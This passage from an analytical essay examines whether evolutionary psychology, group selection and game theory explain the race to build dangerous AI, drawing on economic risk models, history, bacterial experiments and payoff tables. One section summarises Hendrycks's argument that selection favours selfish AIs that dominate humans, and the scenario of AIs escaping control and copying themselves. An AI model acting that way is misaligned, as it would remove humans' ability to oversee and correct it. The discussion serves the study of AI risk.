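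The payoffs in Johnson and Fowler's model fit an AI race less well than the psychology does. In the model, only those who fight bear the cost of fighting. If AI might kill everyone, staying out of the race offers no protection from a rival's mistake. If the cost of fighting (c) includes one's own death and the deaths of one's children, the ratio of the prize's value to that cost (r/c) could be far below any threshold in the paper. The evolutionary argument would then have to rely on a mismatch between the conditions in which people evolved and those of an AI race.

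### Dangers without precedent

A different mismatch argument is that people may not feel alarm about AI, even when they agree that it is dangerous, because it is unlike the dangers our ancestors faced. Those included snakes, heights, strangers and spoiled meat, but never a danger that existed only in technical papers and might arrive in ten years.

Some fears are easier to learn than others. In the 1980s, Michael Cook and Susan Mineka showed edited films of terrified monkeys to laboratory-raised monkeys that had never seen a snake. Monkeys that saw the terror paired with a toy snake became afraid of snakes, but those that saw the same terror paired with flowers did not become afraid of flowers.

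But people can also be very frightened of things their ancestors never encountered. The psychologist Paul Slovic reported in 1987 that when American students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked thirty activities and technologies by risk, both groups put nuclear power first, ahead of smoking and cars. Experts put it twentieth. Radiation is invisible, its effects are delayed, and hardly anyone in these groups could have known a person it had killed. Slovic found that the public tended to be more alarmed by a danger if it was unfamiliar and might kill many people at once. This is closer to Robson's prediction than to the idea that people ignore new dangers.

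AI may simply have lacked vivid accidents. Ord expects this to change if progress is gradual, because people will be able to see what existing systems do instead of having to predict what future ones might do. If people's failure to see the risk were purely evolved, it would be harder to change. In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 46% of Americans already said they were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race.

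### How people judge extinction

Perhaps people see the danger but don't grasp how bad extinction would be. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those participants whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead, or between 80% dead and everyone dead.

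The first difference is greater if we count deaths, but the second is greater if what matters most is that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people and could not recover from losing all of them. Parfit thought the second was greater and correctly expected most people to disagree. The researchers also tried several other versions of the question. The table gives the share of participants who thought the second difference was greater.

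| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| With a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Survivors' descendants have a long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

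Schubert and colleagues concluded that people focus on the immediate deaths and overlook the future that would be lost. The sterility result was not statistically significant in the American sample. People who already regarded reducing existential risk as the most important cause answered differently. Of the 28 who got the standard version and ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 thought the second difference was greater.

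These results are hard to reconcile with an evolved inability to understand extinction, because a few sentences about the future were enough to change most people's answers. Schubert and colleagues left the evolutionary causes to later research. The standard answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because someone who cares mainly about people already alive can reasonably think that the first 80% of deaths matter more than the last 20%. Such a person still has an overwhelming reason to avoid both catastrophes, so the finding doesn't explain why anyone would risk either.

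In surveys from 2022 to 2024, reported in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), the median American put the chance of extinction within about a century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. These answers suggest that people can imagine the danger. But asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority, the median American said 30% and the median Chinese participant said 40%.

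The answers also depended on how the researchers asked the question. When they asked about extinction by itself, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority. When another group ranked reducing the risk against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. It came ahead of car crashes, as Hanson would have expected.

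Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. In one experiment, they first asked participants how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This cut the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but participants were no more willing to put preventing extinction ahead of healthcare or schools. In another experiment, the researchers spent 10 to 15 minutes teaching participants to multiply the probability of an outcome by how good or bad it would be. That didn't change their priorities either.

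Many people, then, accept that extinction is fairly likely, agree that it would be terrible, and still put other things first. This resembles what the AI builders do, but the surveys were about extinction in general, with AI as only one possible cause. Respondents were also choosing how to spend public money, and preferring to fund hospitals over asteroid defences leaves an existing risk in place, which is different from creating a new one.

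### When the gamble looks worth taking

Evolution may not be needed to explain this willingness. People accept dangers every day for the benefits that come with them, and the people building AI expect its benefits to be enormous. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) works out how much risk such benefits could justify. He imagines a planner who cares about everyone equally and can run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everybody. Jones stresses that he made up the 1%.

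He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption. A 1% chance of death is therefore as bad as losing about 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so the planner starts the AI. As people grow richer, their lives become more valuable compared with further growth, and the planner stops when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption.

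How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. In that case, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accepts a 1-in-3 chance of extinction over that period. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the risk costs 12% of consumption at the start, and the planner never turns the AI on.

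Economists often assume that extra consumption loses its value faster than this. They describe the rate with a number, γ, which equals 1 for logarithmic utility. If γ is 2, Jones's figures make welfare equal to 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption compared with today's. Welfare is 6 now and could never exceed 7, however rich people became. The planner then runs the AI for only four and a half years and accepts a 4% risk.

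Jones also considered a single gamble, in which all the risk comes at the moment people adopt the AI. The table gives the highest chance of extinction the planner would accept.

| If the AI works, it brings | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
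| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

For someone with γ of 2 or 3, infinite wealth barely matters, but a longer life matters a lot. In the model, halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and people don't tire of extra years the way they tire of extra goods. Amodei's 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe is far too high for someone who wants AI only for economic growth, but just within the acceptable limit for someone who expects it to double the human lifespan. Amodei says he went into AI to cure diseases, which makes accepting that risk easier to defend than if he wanted only economic growth.

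Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this reasoning much further. Bostrom, the philosopher who had asked Geoffrey Hinton why he worked on AI, compares superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to dangerous surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only the interests of people who are already alive. They have about 40 years left on average. If AI could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it now increases life expectancy if

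(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97%. If AI would add only 20 years instead, the limit falls to 33%.

Waiting may be better still because safety research could lower the risk, although people would keep dying in the meantime. In Bostrom's model, the best delay is about eight months if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, and 9.4 years if it starts at 50%. If people also value each future year 3% less than the year before, the delays grow to 2.6 and 11.3 years.

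The 97% figure depends on averaging very unequal outcomes. At a 96% risk, life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56, but only because a 4% chance of living 1,400 years outweighs a 96% chance that everyone dies at once. The gamblers who all ate the same mushroom also had a high average payoff. Bostrom later allows for people who value extra years less when they already have many, which makes waiting more attractive. He leaves the interests of future generations to other work. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* objected that counting years of life leaves out much of what living people care about, such as their children and the survival of the world. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström called the case for hurrying, which he found in recent papers by both Bostrom and Amodei, abhorrent in present circumstances.

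Both calculations treat shared and independent risk alike. For Jones's planner, a 10% chance of human extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Jones notes that many people feel the two are different, and that counting this feeling could lower the risk they should accept. Robson's work offers one reason they might feel this way. On this point, then, the evolved attitude to risk would make people more cautious than the calculation, which supports the gamble without including any evolved bias.

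There is no evidence that AI builders made their decisions by reasoning like Jones's planner. His model also predicts that poor people should be the most willing to gamble on economic growth, because they gain the most from it, yet the people racing to build AI are very rich and live in rich countries. This may be because only the rich can afford to build advanced AI, or because they want longer lives rather than more goods. A person with a billion dollars can't do much with a second billion but might give a lot for another hundred years of life.

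The builders also face a different choice from the planner's. If AI goes well, they stand to gain more money and fame than almost anyone else, but if it kills everyone, they die like everyone else. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that a risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. A builder who neither underestimates the danger nor inherited a love of gambling can therefore still take a larger risk than the public would choose.

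## Does selection between groups favour technology that endangers everyone?

Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand began buying muskets from European traders in the early nineteenth century. In 1821 the Ngāpuhi chief Hongi Hika came home from England and Sydney with several hundred muskets, and his war parties killed or enslaved thousands of people from tribes that had few guns or none. Those tribes then had to get muskets too. Traders wanted flax fibre in return, so many communities moved to the damp lowlands where flax grew and spent their days scraping it instead of growing food. Perhaps 20,000 people died in these wars, out of a population of about 100,000. The fighting faded in the 1830s, when nearly every tribe had guns.

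The tribes had not evolved a new taste for danger since 1800. What had changed was that their neighbours had guns. This is an example of selection between groups, and the general argument about dangerous technology has four steps:

1. Groups differ in their technology.
2. Some technologies make a group more powerful than its neighbours.
3. Powerful groups conquer the others, outgrow them or frighten them into copying.
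4. Technology that gives power therefore spreads, whether or not anyone wants the result.

The last step is about power, and many things that make a state powerful, such as clean water, endanger nobody. But a harm that falls equally on every group does nothing to stop a technology from spreading. If a new technology benefits its owner by 10 and harms every group, including the owner, by 20, the owner ends up 10 worse off but still gains on its rivals, which end up 20 worse off.

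The three routes in the third step work at very different speeds. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson collected records of warfare in New Guinea and found that between 1.6% and 31.3% of local groups died out in each generation, depending on the region. They estimated that at those rates a single useful practice would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread. Growth is slow too. If two states start at the same size and one grows by 1% a year and the other by 0.5%, the first is 2.7 times as large after 200 years. Copying is much faster, and took the Māori about twenty years.

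So if selection between groups explains anything about AI, it must work mostly through copying. This makes the process less mechanical than it looks, because groups copy when their members decide they should.

### Dafoe on military and economic competition

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now leads work on frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, published a version of this argument in 2015. He was replying to historians who reject technological determinism because they find people making choices whenever they look closely at an invention. According to an old slogan, technology merely opens a door and forces nobody through it. Dafoe responded in a February 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Groups can ignore a new technology for a while, but once one of them gains an advantage from it,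 the rest must adopt it or lose resources to that group.

Dafoe describes selection at several levels. Two people can build more or less what they like, but if they want their invention to be everywhere, they will need money, so it has to survive economic competition. Their society has to survive its neighbours' armies. The natural environment is the level above that, since a society that wins its wars can still ruin the land it lives on. A historian who studies a single workshop for a year will rarely see the higher levels at work. Dafoe compares such historians to scientists who explain waves by wind and thrown stones and dismiss a colleague's odd idea that the moon moves the sea.

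His main example is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, the government brought gunmaking under central control, and for two centuries Japan largely avoided foreign technology. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived in steamships that could move against the wind. He demonstrated his cannons, demanded trade and promised to come back with more ships. Within fifteen years a revolution replaced the shogun's government, and the new rulers sent people abroad to learn everything they could about Western industry.

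Dafoe overstates the case when he says that the Japanese lost the technology of firearms altogether. Japanese gunsmiths kept making matchlocks, which farmers used to scare off wild boar. But Japan did fall far behind, and foreign warships ended its freedom to remain behind. That freedom had lasted two hundred years, which is a long time by the standards of AI. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, pointed out that the sea protected Japan, while the peoples of the Asian steppe had no such protection.

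Japan is also an unusually clear case, as Dafoe acknowledges. Most governments imagine losing a war and change course before any warships arrive, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel so that a bad design fails there and not in the air. Dafoe calls this vicarious selection, a term he takes from a historian of aviation. Including it makes his theory more realistic but harder to test, because a government that arms itself out of national pride looks much like one that arms itself out of fear. He also accepts that military competition has declined a great deal in modern times, though he thinks claims about falling behind an adversary still influence politics.

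If Dafoe is right, countries should adopt technology faster when they have more to fear from each other. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, found this pattern over the past two hundred years. Countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among several states than when it was concentrated in a few. This is decent support for Dafoe, although such periods are few and differ in many other ways.

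Dafoe's theory doesn't fully explain why people build things that could kill everyone. If governments act on what they foresee, they can foresee a shared disaster as well as a defeat. Perry's ships gave Japan no reason to think that steam engines would destroy both Japan and America. A government that believed AI would destroy both it and its rivals would have a reason to stop, or at least to look for a way for them all to stop together. Dafoe's theory doesn't predict whether this fear would be stronger than the fear of defeat.

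### Only one planet

Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024) are more pessimistic in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene* (the Anthropocene is the period in which humans have changed the whole planet). They argue that human history has worked like a ratchet. A group that learns to control its environment better, by hunting together or digging canals, gets more food and energy. It grows, spreads and needs still more, and its larger population can then control a larger environment. Over human evolution, they write, the size of human groups has increased about a hundred million times.

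Rules for managing the damage come later. A society builds whaling ships, runs short of whales and only then agrees to limit whaling. Waring and colleagues think that such rules usually arise within a society whose size matches the problem, which is why strong fines for pollution are more common within countries than between them. No society is large enough to match today's environmental dangers, which are global.

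Selection could in principle produce global restraint if there were many Earths. Suppose people on half of 1,000 Earths restrained themselves and ran a 1% risk of destroying themselves each century, while people on the other half ran a 10% risk. After ten centuries, about 452 of the restrained Earths would survive and about 174 of the others. If the survivors then resettled the dead planets, restraint would spread further. But as Waring and colleagues put it, "The problem is we have only one patch." They think competition between groups on that patch favours whoever extracts the most.

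The reasoning about planets is sound, but it rules out only one way people could come to restrain themselves globally. They could also do so by thinking ahead, and Waring and colleagues admit that the models they rely on leave out foresight. Countries have already made global agreements without any competition between planets. Waring and colleagues list some of these, including the Montreal Protocol, under which countries stopped making most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

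Waring and colleagues offer only thin evidence that selection currently favours harm. They show that countries with higher scores for human development emit more carbon per person, and that corporations with more revenue emit more carbon in total. The second correlation would appear even if emitting carbon gave a company no advantage, because bigger companies do more of everything. Countries can also cut emissions while their economies grow, as Britain has by roughly half since 1990. Waring and colleagues acknowledge that few people have measured the strength of selection between human groups. They write mainly about climate and resources, with nuclear weapons as one example of what conflict between groups can produce, and they expect extinction, if it comes this way, only in the very distant future.

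*Evolution of the polycrisis* (Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues, 2024), a related paper in the same journal issue, does mention AI. It starts from the evolutionary trap, biologists' term for a mismatch that leads an animal to prefer something harmful. Seabirds, for example, eat floating plastic because they can't tell it from plankton. The paper lists 14 traps for humanity as a whole. To count, each had to begin as something useful, do harm globally (or threaten to) and become harder to escape over time.

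One of the 14 traps is "existential technology", which Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues attribute to arms races and illustrate with nuclear weapons. Another is "technological autonomy", meaning reliance on automated systems, such as AI and robotics, that may stop serving human needs. The researchers rate the first as fully advanced, with a mixed trend, and the second as less advanced but growing.

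These ratings are expert opinion. Ten of the paper's authors proposed the traps in writing, and the list was settled at two half-day workshops at the Stockholm Resilience Centre. Three of the authors then rated the traps, using published studies and some data. They describe the result as a first step "rather than conclusive". Existential technology is supposedly a trap because it is permanent. That is true of the knowledge of how to make a nuclear bomb, but it fits less well with the fall in the number of warheads since 1986. The list helps show how AI might resemble other problems, but it gives no independent evidence that selection between groups caused any of them.

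### Ten thousand years of weapons

The best data on how military technology spread come from before the Industrial Revolution. *Rise of the war machines* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021) used Seshat, a databank of historical and archaeological records, to follow 35 areas of the world, each about 100 kilometres square, over almost 10,000 years. The sample covers 373 political units, from independent villages to empires. For every century, the researchers noted which of 46 military technologies people in each area used. These included metals, bows and other projectile weapons, hand-held weapons, armour, transport animals and fortifications.

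They then asked what predicted an area's level of military technology a century later. The best predictor by far was its current level. The table shows the other predictors in their best model. Each number is the change in military technology, in standard deviations, that goes with an increase of one standard deviation in the predictor.

| Predictor, one century earlier | Effect |
|---|---|
| Spread of iron and cavalry | 0.047 |
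| World population | 0.039 |
| Advanced technology in areas with related languages | 0.037 |
| Closeness to the Silk Routes | 0.027 |
| Farm productivity | 0.020 |

The effects are small over a single century but can add up over many. Farm productivity was the least reliable predictor and had no clear effect in some of the checks. A state's size and the sophistication of its government made no detectable difference. Empires got better weapons through contact with places where armies already had them, and when the world had many people to invent them.

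This fits Dafoe's account fairly well. Horse archers from the steppe threatened the farming societies to their south, which then adopted cavalry and built better defences, and the pressure spread outward from there. But it also fits a simpler explanation, in which useful ideas travel along trade routes. To tell the two apart, we would need to know whether areas copied new weapons or were taken over by armies that had them. Turchin and colleagues could not separate these and left the question to future work.

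In 2022 Turchin and other colleagues used the same databank to study the reverse effect, of weapons on states. Among the causes they compared, the best predictors of how large and complex societies later became were farming and military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry. This supports the theory more directly, since it suggests that weapons helped some societies to grow at others' expense. But the two results are not independent, because both rely on the Seshat databank, and there are few others to compare them with. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical research on history, found eight quantitative studies of social complexity, six of which draw on Seshat.

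I think these studies together make it likely that competition between societies helped to spread weapons. But none of the weapons in the data could have destroyed the society that owned them along with its enemies. Biology is a better place to look for a case in which selection favours something fatal to everyone.

### How selection can wipe out a population

The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* survives starvation by cooperating. Thousands of cells gather into a mound, where most die and some of the rest become tough spores that can survive until food returns. Certain mutants cheat by forming more than their share of the spores in mounds they share with normal cells, though they form spores poorly on their own.

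In 2003 Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer mixed mutant cheaters with normal bacteria and put them through several rounds of starvation and regrowth. Some cheaters became common without doing much damage. Others caused a crash that killed off the cheaters but spared the normal cells. In some mixtures, the cheaters spread until there were too few normal cells to make spores, and the whole population died.

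Selection can favour a trait that drives the whole population extinct, which biologists call evolutionary suicide. Suppose that when a share *p* of the population cheats, each cooperator leaves 10(1 − *p*) offspring and each cheater leaves three times as many. The ratio of cheaters to cooperators then triples every generation. If cheaters start at 1%, they make up 71% of the population after five generations and 98.5% after eight. By then the average individual leaves only 0.44 offspring, so the population is shrinking by more than half each generation. Selection still favours cheating, because a cheater still leaves three times as many offspring as a cooperator.

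The outcome can be different if the population is divided into many separate parts. In 1950 Australian scientists released the myxoma virus to kill rabbits. The original strain killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected, usually within two weeks, which gave mosquitoes little time to carry it to another rabbit. Within a few years, the most common strains killed more slowly and left between 5% and 30% of infected rabbits alive. Because the virus had millions of rabbits to infect, strains that killed their hosts too quickly could lose to strains that didn't. Each bacterial population that died out in Fiegna and Velicer's experiment had only one dish. Humanity is in the same position as those bacteria, which is what Waring and colleagues mean by a single patch.

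The comparison has limits. Bacteria, unlike people, can't notice that spores are running short and agree to stop cheating. The cheaters also did well by taking from the cooperators around them, whereas a company that builds dangerous AI may gain without taking anything from a more careful one. Still, the experiment answers a common objection by showing that evolution can favour behaviour that leads to extinction, as long as the behaviour benefits the individuals that have it until the end.

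### Is intelligence good for survival?

A more sweeping argument is that the danger comes from intelligence itself. In 1995 the biologist Ernst Mayr and the astronomer Carl Sagan debated whether it was worth searching for messages from other civilisations. Mayr thought the search was hopeless. He estimated that as many as 50 billion species had lived on Earth, and only one had developed the kind of intelligence needed to build a civilisation. If intelligence were such an advantage, he reasoned, it should have evolved more often, as eyes have. Sagan replied that intelligence could evolve by many routes, each unlikely, and that other things being equal it is better to be smart than stupid. He also saw a general trend towards larger brains in the fossil record.

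Mayr argued that high intelligence rarely evolves. A trait can be rare because it is hard to evolve or maintain, and still greatly help a species that has it survive. The linguist Noam Chomsky later retold the exchange as a warning that intelligence may be a "lethal mutation", which is a stronger claim and needs different evidence.

Klotz (2026) points out in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, while horseshoe crabs, which have very little brain, have survived for over 450 million years and through several mass extinctions. When an asteroid wiped out about three-quarters of all species 66 million years ago, small animals that burrowed or ate almost anything tended to survive, and large brains did not obviously help. Humans have since invented nuclear weapons and may soon be able to engineer plagues worse than natural ones. Klotz calls this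 the existential risk paradox. He argues that general intelligence is the only survival strategy in the history of life that threatens the species using it, and that AI with general intelligence would inherit the problem even if it shared its makers' aims.

The horseshoe crab comparison is flawed because Klotz compares one species, *Homo sapiens*, with a group of species, most of them extinct, with only four alive today. A fair comparison would be between horseshoe crabs and mammals, which have existed for more than 200 million years. He also picks his examples from the survivors. Nearly all species that ever lived lacked general intelligence, and nearly all of them are extinct, so horseshoe crabs show that a species can last without general intelligence, but not that species without it last longer.

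Klotz's claim about other survival strategies also looks wrong. Bacteria have no neurons, but those in Fiegna and Velicer's experiment destroyed their own population. Cyanobacteria, which he praises for lasting billions of years, filled the air with oxygen. Some geologists think the oxygen removed a gas that had kept the Earth warm, and that most of the planet froze as a result. If so, cyanobacteria came close to killing themselves and almost everything else.

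It is also hard to learn anything from one case. Humans have lived with nuclear weapons since 1945. If the weapons carried a 1% risk of extinction each year, humans would have had about a 44% chance of surviving the first 81 years. If the risk were 0.1%, the chance would be 92%. Human survival therefore does little to distinguish between the two risks, especially since nobody would be around to record an extinction. Other hominins add a few more cases, but they give Klotz little support. *Homo erectus* made hand-axes, probably used fire and lasted well over a million years. As far as anyone knows, no hominin species has died out because of its own inventions.

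Klotz accepts that 300,000 years is far too short to judge, and he claims only that the value of intelligence remains unproven. He also considers the reply that a clever enough species could save itself from an asteroid, but says that nobody has tested this under the relevant conditions. NASA partly tested it in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into a small asteroid, which shortened the asteroid's orbit around a larger one by about half an hour.

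Klotz's remaining claims are that the same knowledge can help or harm, as it did with smallpox, and that the powers it brings can grow faster than people's ability to predict their effects. That seems right, but we know it from the history of physics and medicine, and the example of horseshoe crabs adds no further evidence. It also isn't really an argument about selection, because it would be just as true if humans had no evolutionary history.

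### Are AI companies under selection?

Kristian Rönn, a Swedish entrepreneur, applies selection directly to companies. His 2024 book *The Darwinian Trap* argues that natural selection works on anything that meets three conditions: variation, inheritance and differential success. His summary, *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks*, gives the example of social media. One platform adds an endless feed, its users stay longer, and its competitors have to do the same. People end up unable to put down their phones, even if nobody intended it. Rönn calls such pressures "Darwinian demons" and finds them in cancer, overfishing, tax havens and exaggerated research results.

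Rönn thinks that competition for resources and power has driven people from stone axes to nuclear bombs, and is now driving the United States and China towards superintelligence. At some point, he writes, these arms races become inevitable because a state can't simply opt out. His example is Los Alamos, where scientists believed they were racing Germany to the atomic bomb. But the race with Germany can't be the whole explanation, because the work continued after Joseph Rotblat and others learned that Germany had dropped out. Most states have also opted out of building nuclear weapons.

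Some of his examples from nature are also oversimplified. He says that the pressure to replicate makes viruses cause severe infections, but the myxoma virus shows that this pressure can also make infections milder. We have to work out case by case whether selection favours recklessness, so we should check each of the three conditions for AI companies.

Companies vary in how they release AI models. Some publish a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), so anyone can run and alter the model, while others keep the weights secret. Some delay a model for months of testing that others would skip.

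Practices also pass between companies, though not much like genes. Anthropic is something like a child of OpenAI, because Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI to start it and took with them what they knew about training large language models. More often, companies copy their rivals. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?* that this copying mixes the lines of descent and makes the process less like natural selection in the strict sense. They class human societies as marginal cases too, because societies grow and shrink without clearly reproducing.

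Copying can also spread caution. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied its safeguards to the dangerous abilities of its models. OpenAI published its own version three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

The theory is weakest on differential success, which requires companies to fail or flourish because of how careful they are. Very few AI developers have had time to do either. Waring and colleagues cite an estimate of 300 million companies in the world, with an average life of less than 20 years, against about 200 countries that last around 250 years. At those rates, more than 15 million companies close each year and less than one country ends. Selection among companies in general therefore has many closures to act on. But if there are ten leading AI developers and they last as long as other companies, only about one would close every two years. Even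 if all of those that closed had been careful, it would take a long time to be sure that they closed because of it.

The cases so far support different answers. Google had a capable chatbot in 2021 but kept it from the public, partly because it made things up. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and millions of people began using it, Google rushed to release a competitor within months. Google survived and adapted by becoming less cautious, as a tribe might adapt by buying muskets.

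Anthropic had also finished a chatbot by the summer of 2022, and held it back partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI started one anyway and became famous. Anthropic still became one of the most valuable AI companies, although a simple version of Rönn's theory implies that waiting should have badly hurt it. Its reputation for care may even have helped it win business customers. Inflection, an AI company that Mustafa Suleyman co-founded, did lose most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024, but apparently because it had not found a way to make enough money.

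There is good evidence that AI companies are under pressure to have capable models, as Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus, but much less evidence that they are under pressure to be careless. Companies face both pressures only when care takes time or money that their rivals don't spend, and when customers don't reward that care.

In other industries, selection has sometimes favoured safety. An airline whose planes keep crashing loses passengers to safer airlines, and regulators and surviving airlines learn from each accident. This works because a crash leaves most people alive to respond to it. Selection could likewise remove an AI company whose products often give bad medical advice, but if a company's AI killed everyone, no careful rival would be left to take over its customers. Market competition gives no protection against dangers of that kind, so caution has to come from people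 who anticipate the disaster.

### Selection among the AIs themselves

The arguments above concern selection among the people and organisations that build AI. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that selection also acts on the AIs themselves, because they vary, developers copy features of successful ones, and the systems best at getting copied will be the most common. Since natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, he expects AIs to become selfish and eventually to dominate humans.

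Boudry and Friederich reply that this confuses blind selection with breeding. Dogs also evolved by selection, but many breeds are gentle and obedient because people decided which dogs had puppies. Developers similarly decide which AI systems to release and build on. Heylighen (2026) adds in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models lack the drive for self-preservation that living things evolved, since they produce answers for others and don't have to keep themselves alive.

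People can also breed for dangerous traits. They have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. A company afraid of losing customers might select for persuasive or independent systems without thinking much about the consequences. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that if AIs escaped human control, copied themselves and competed for money and computing power, they would be under natural selection in the full sense, and that this could be very dangerous for people.

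## What does evolution add to the collective action account of the AI race?

AI companies might race even if no selection acted on them, because each could decide that going faster is its best move. If this collective action account explains the race by itself, evolution can at most explain why people have the wants and fears that the account assumes.

### One game played two ways

Suppose two AI labs each choose between careful and fast development. The table gives one lab's payoff, and the other lab faces the same numbers.

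| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | 0 |
| Fast | 5 | 1 |

A lab that reasons about this will choose to go fast. If its rival is careful, going fast brings 5 instead of 3, and if its rival goes fast, it brings 1 instead of 0. The rival reasons the same way, so both get 1, when they would have got 3 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each do better by betraying the other.

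Now suppose that nobody reasons about what to do. Many labs meet in random pairs, and sometimes a lab copies the practice of one that is doing better. If 90% of labs are careful, a careful lab earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 on average, while a fast lab earns 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6, so fast development spreads. When only 10% of labs are still careful, they earn 0.3 and the fast ones earn 1.4, so fast development keeps spreading until every lab is fast and earns 1.

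Labs that reason about their payoffs and labs that copy successful rivals end up behaving the same way, because both follow the payoffs. If we already know the payoffs, learning that the labs' behavior evolved tells us little more. To add something, an evolutionary account must explain where the payoffs come from or show that copying sometimes leads labs to act differently than reasoning would.

### Adding a danger that everyone shares

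The first table leaves out catastrophe. Suppose that if either lab is fast, there is a 3% chance of a disaster that lowers each lab's payoff by 100. Each lab's expected payoff then falls by 3 in every outcome except the one in which both are careful.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | −3 |
| Fast | 2 | −2 |

Being careful is now the best response to a careful rival, because it yields 3 instead of 2. Going fast is still the best response to a fast rival, who has already created the danger. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer if they all stay at their posts, but who may each leave to chase a passing hare. Both labs prefer that both be careful, and once they are, neither has a reason to change. But each lab has to be confident enough that the other will be careful before it has reason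 to be careful itself.

If a share *p* of labs is careful, careful labs earn 6*p* − 3 on average and fast ones earn 4*p* − 2. Careful development therefore spreads by copying once more than half of the labs are careful. The same threshold applies to a lab that reasons about its choice instead of copying. It should be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful. If the shared loss is *L* instead of 3, the threshold becomes 1/(*L* − 1), which is 25% for a loss of 5 and 67% for a loss of 2.5. If the loss is 2 or less, no amount of trust makes careful development the better choice, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

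Two labs with the same payoffs may race or hold back, depending on how dangerous they think AI is and how much they trust each other.

Here, though, labs that copy success can act differently from labs that reason, because only reasoning can take account of a disaster that has not happened yet. If the chance of disaster is 3% a year, there is a 54% chance that twenty years will pass without one. During those years, fast labs earn the payoffs in the first table, and careful labs see them earning 5 while they earn 3 or less. Labs that copy will give up being careful, although labs that reasoned could have stayed careful indefinitely. Evolutionary thinking does contribute this point, but the process requires only imitation, not genes. It also describes the AI companies imperfectly, since their leaders constantly talk about the disaster.

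### Which game resembles AI?

People who think the race can't be stopped usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, quotes two of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a country only months behind might never catch up, so any treaty would be very unstable. Hunter Ash argued that deterrence works less well for AI than for nuclear weapons. A country can build a bomb without using it, and its enemies hold back because they fear retaliation. But Ash argued that building a superhuman AI is the same act as using it, so the loser can't retaliate. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom from AI is well above 50%.

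The post replies with a small model. Winning the race with an AI that stays under control is worth *W*, and losing to a rival's AI costs the same amount. Disaster costs *D*, and *q* is the chance that the winner loses control. If neither side builds, nothing changes. A side that builds while the other pauses can expect (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. This is negative, which makes pausing the best reply to a pause, once *q* is greater than

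*W*/(*W* + *D*).

Ash's 50% limit is right only if disaster is no worse than winning is good. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the limit is 10%, which is the lower end of Amodei's estimate.

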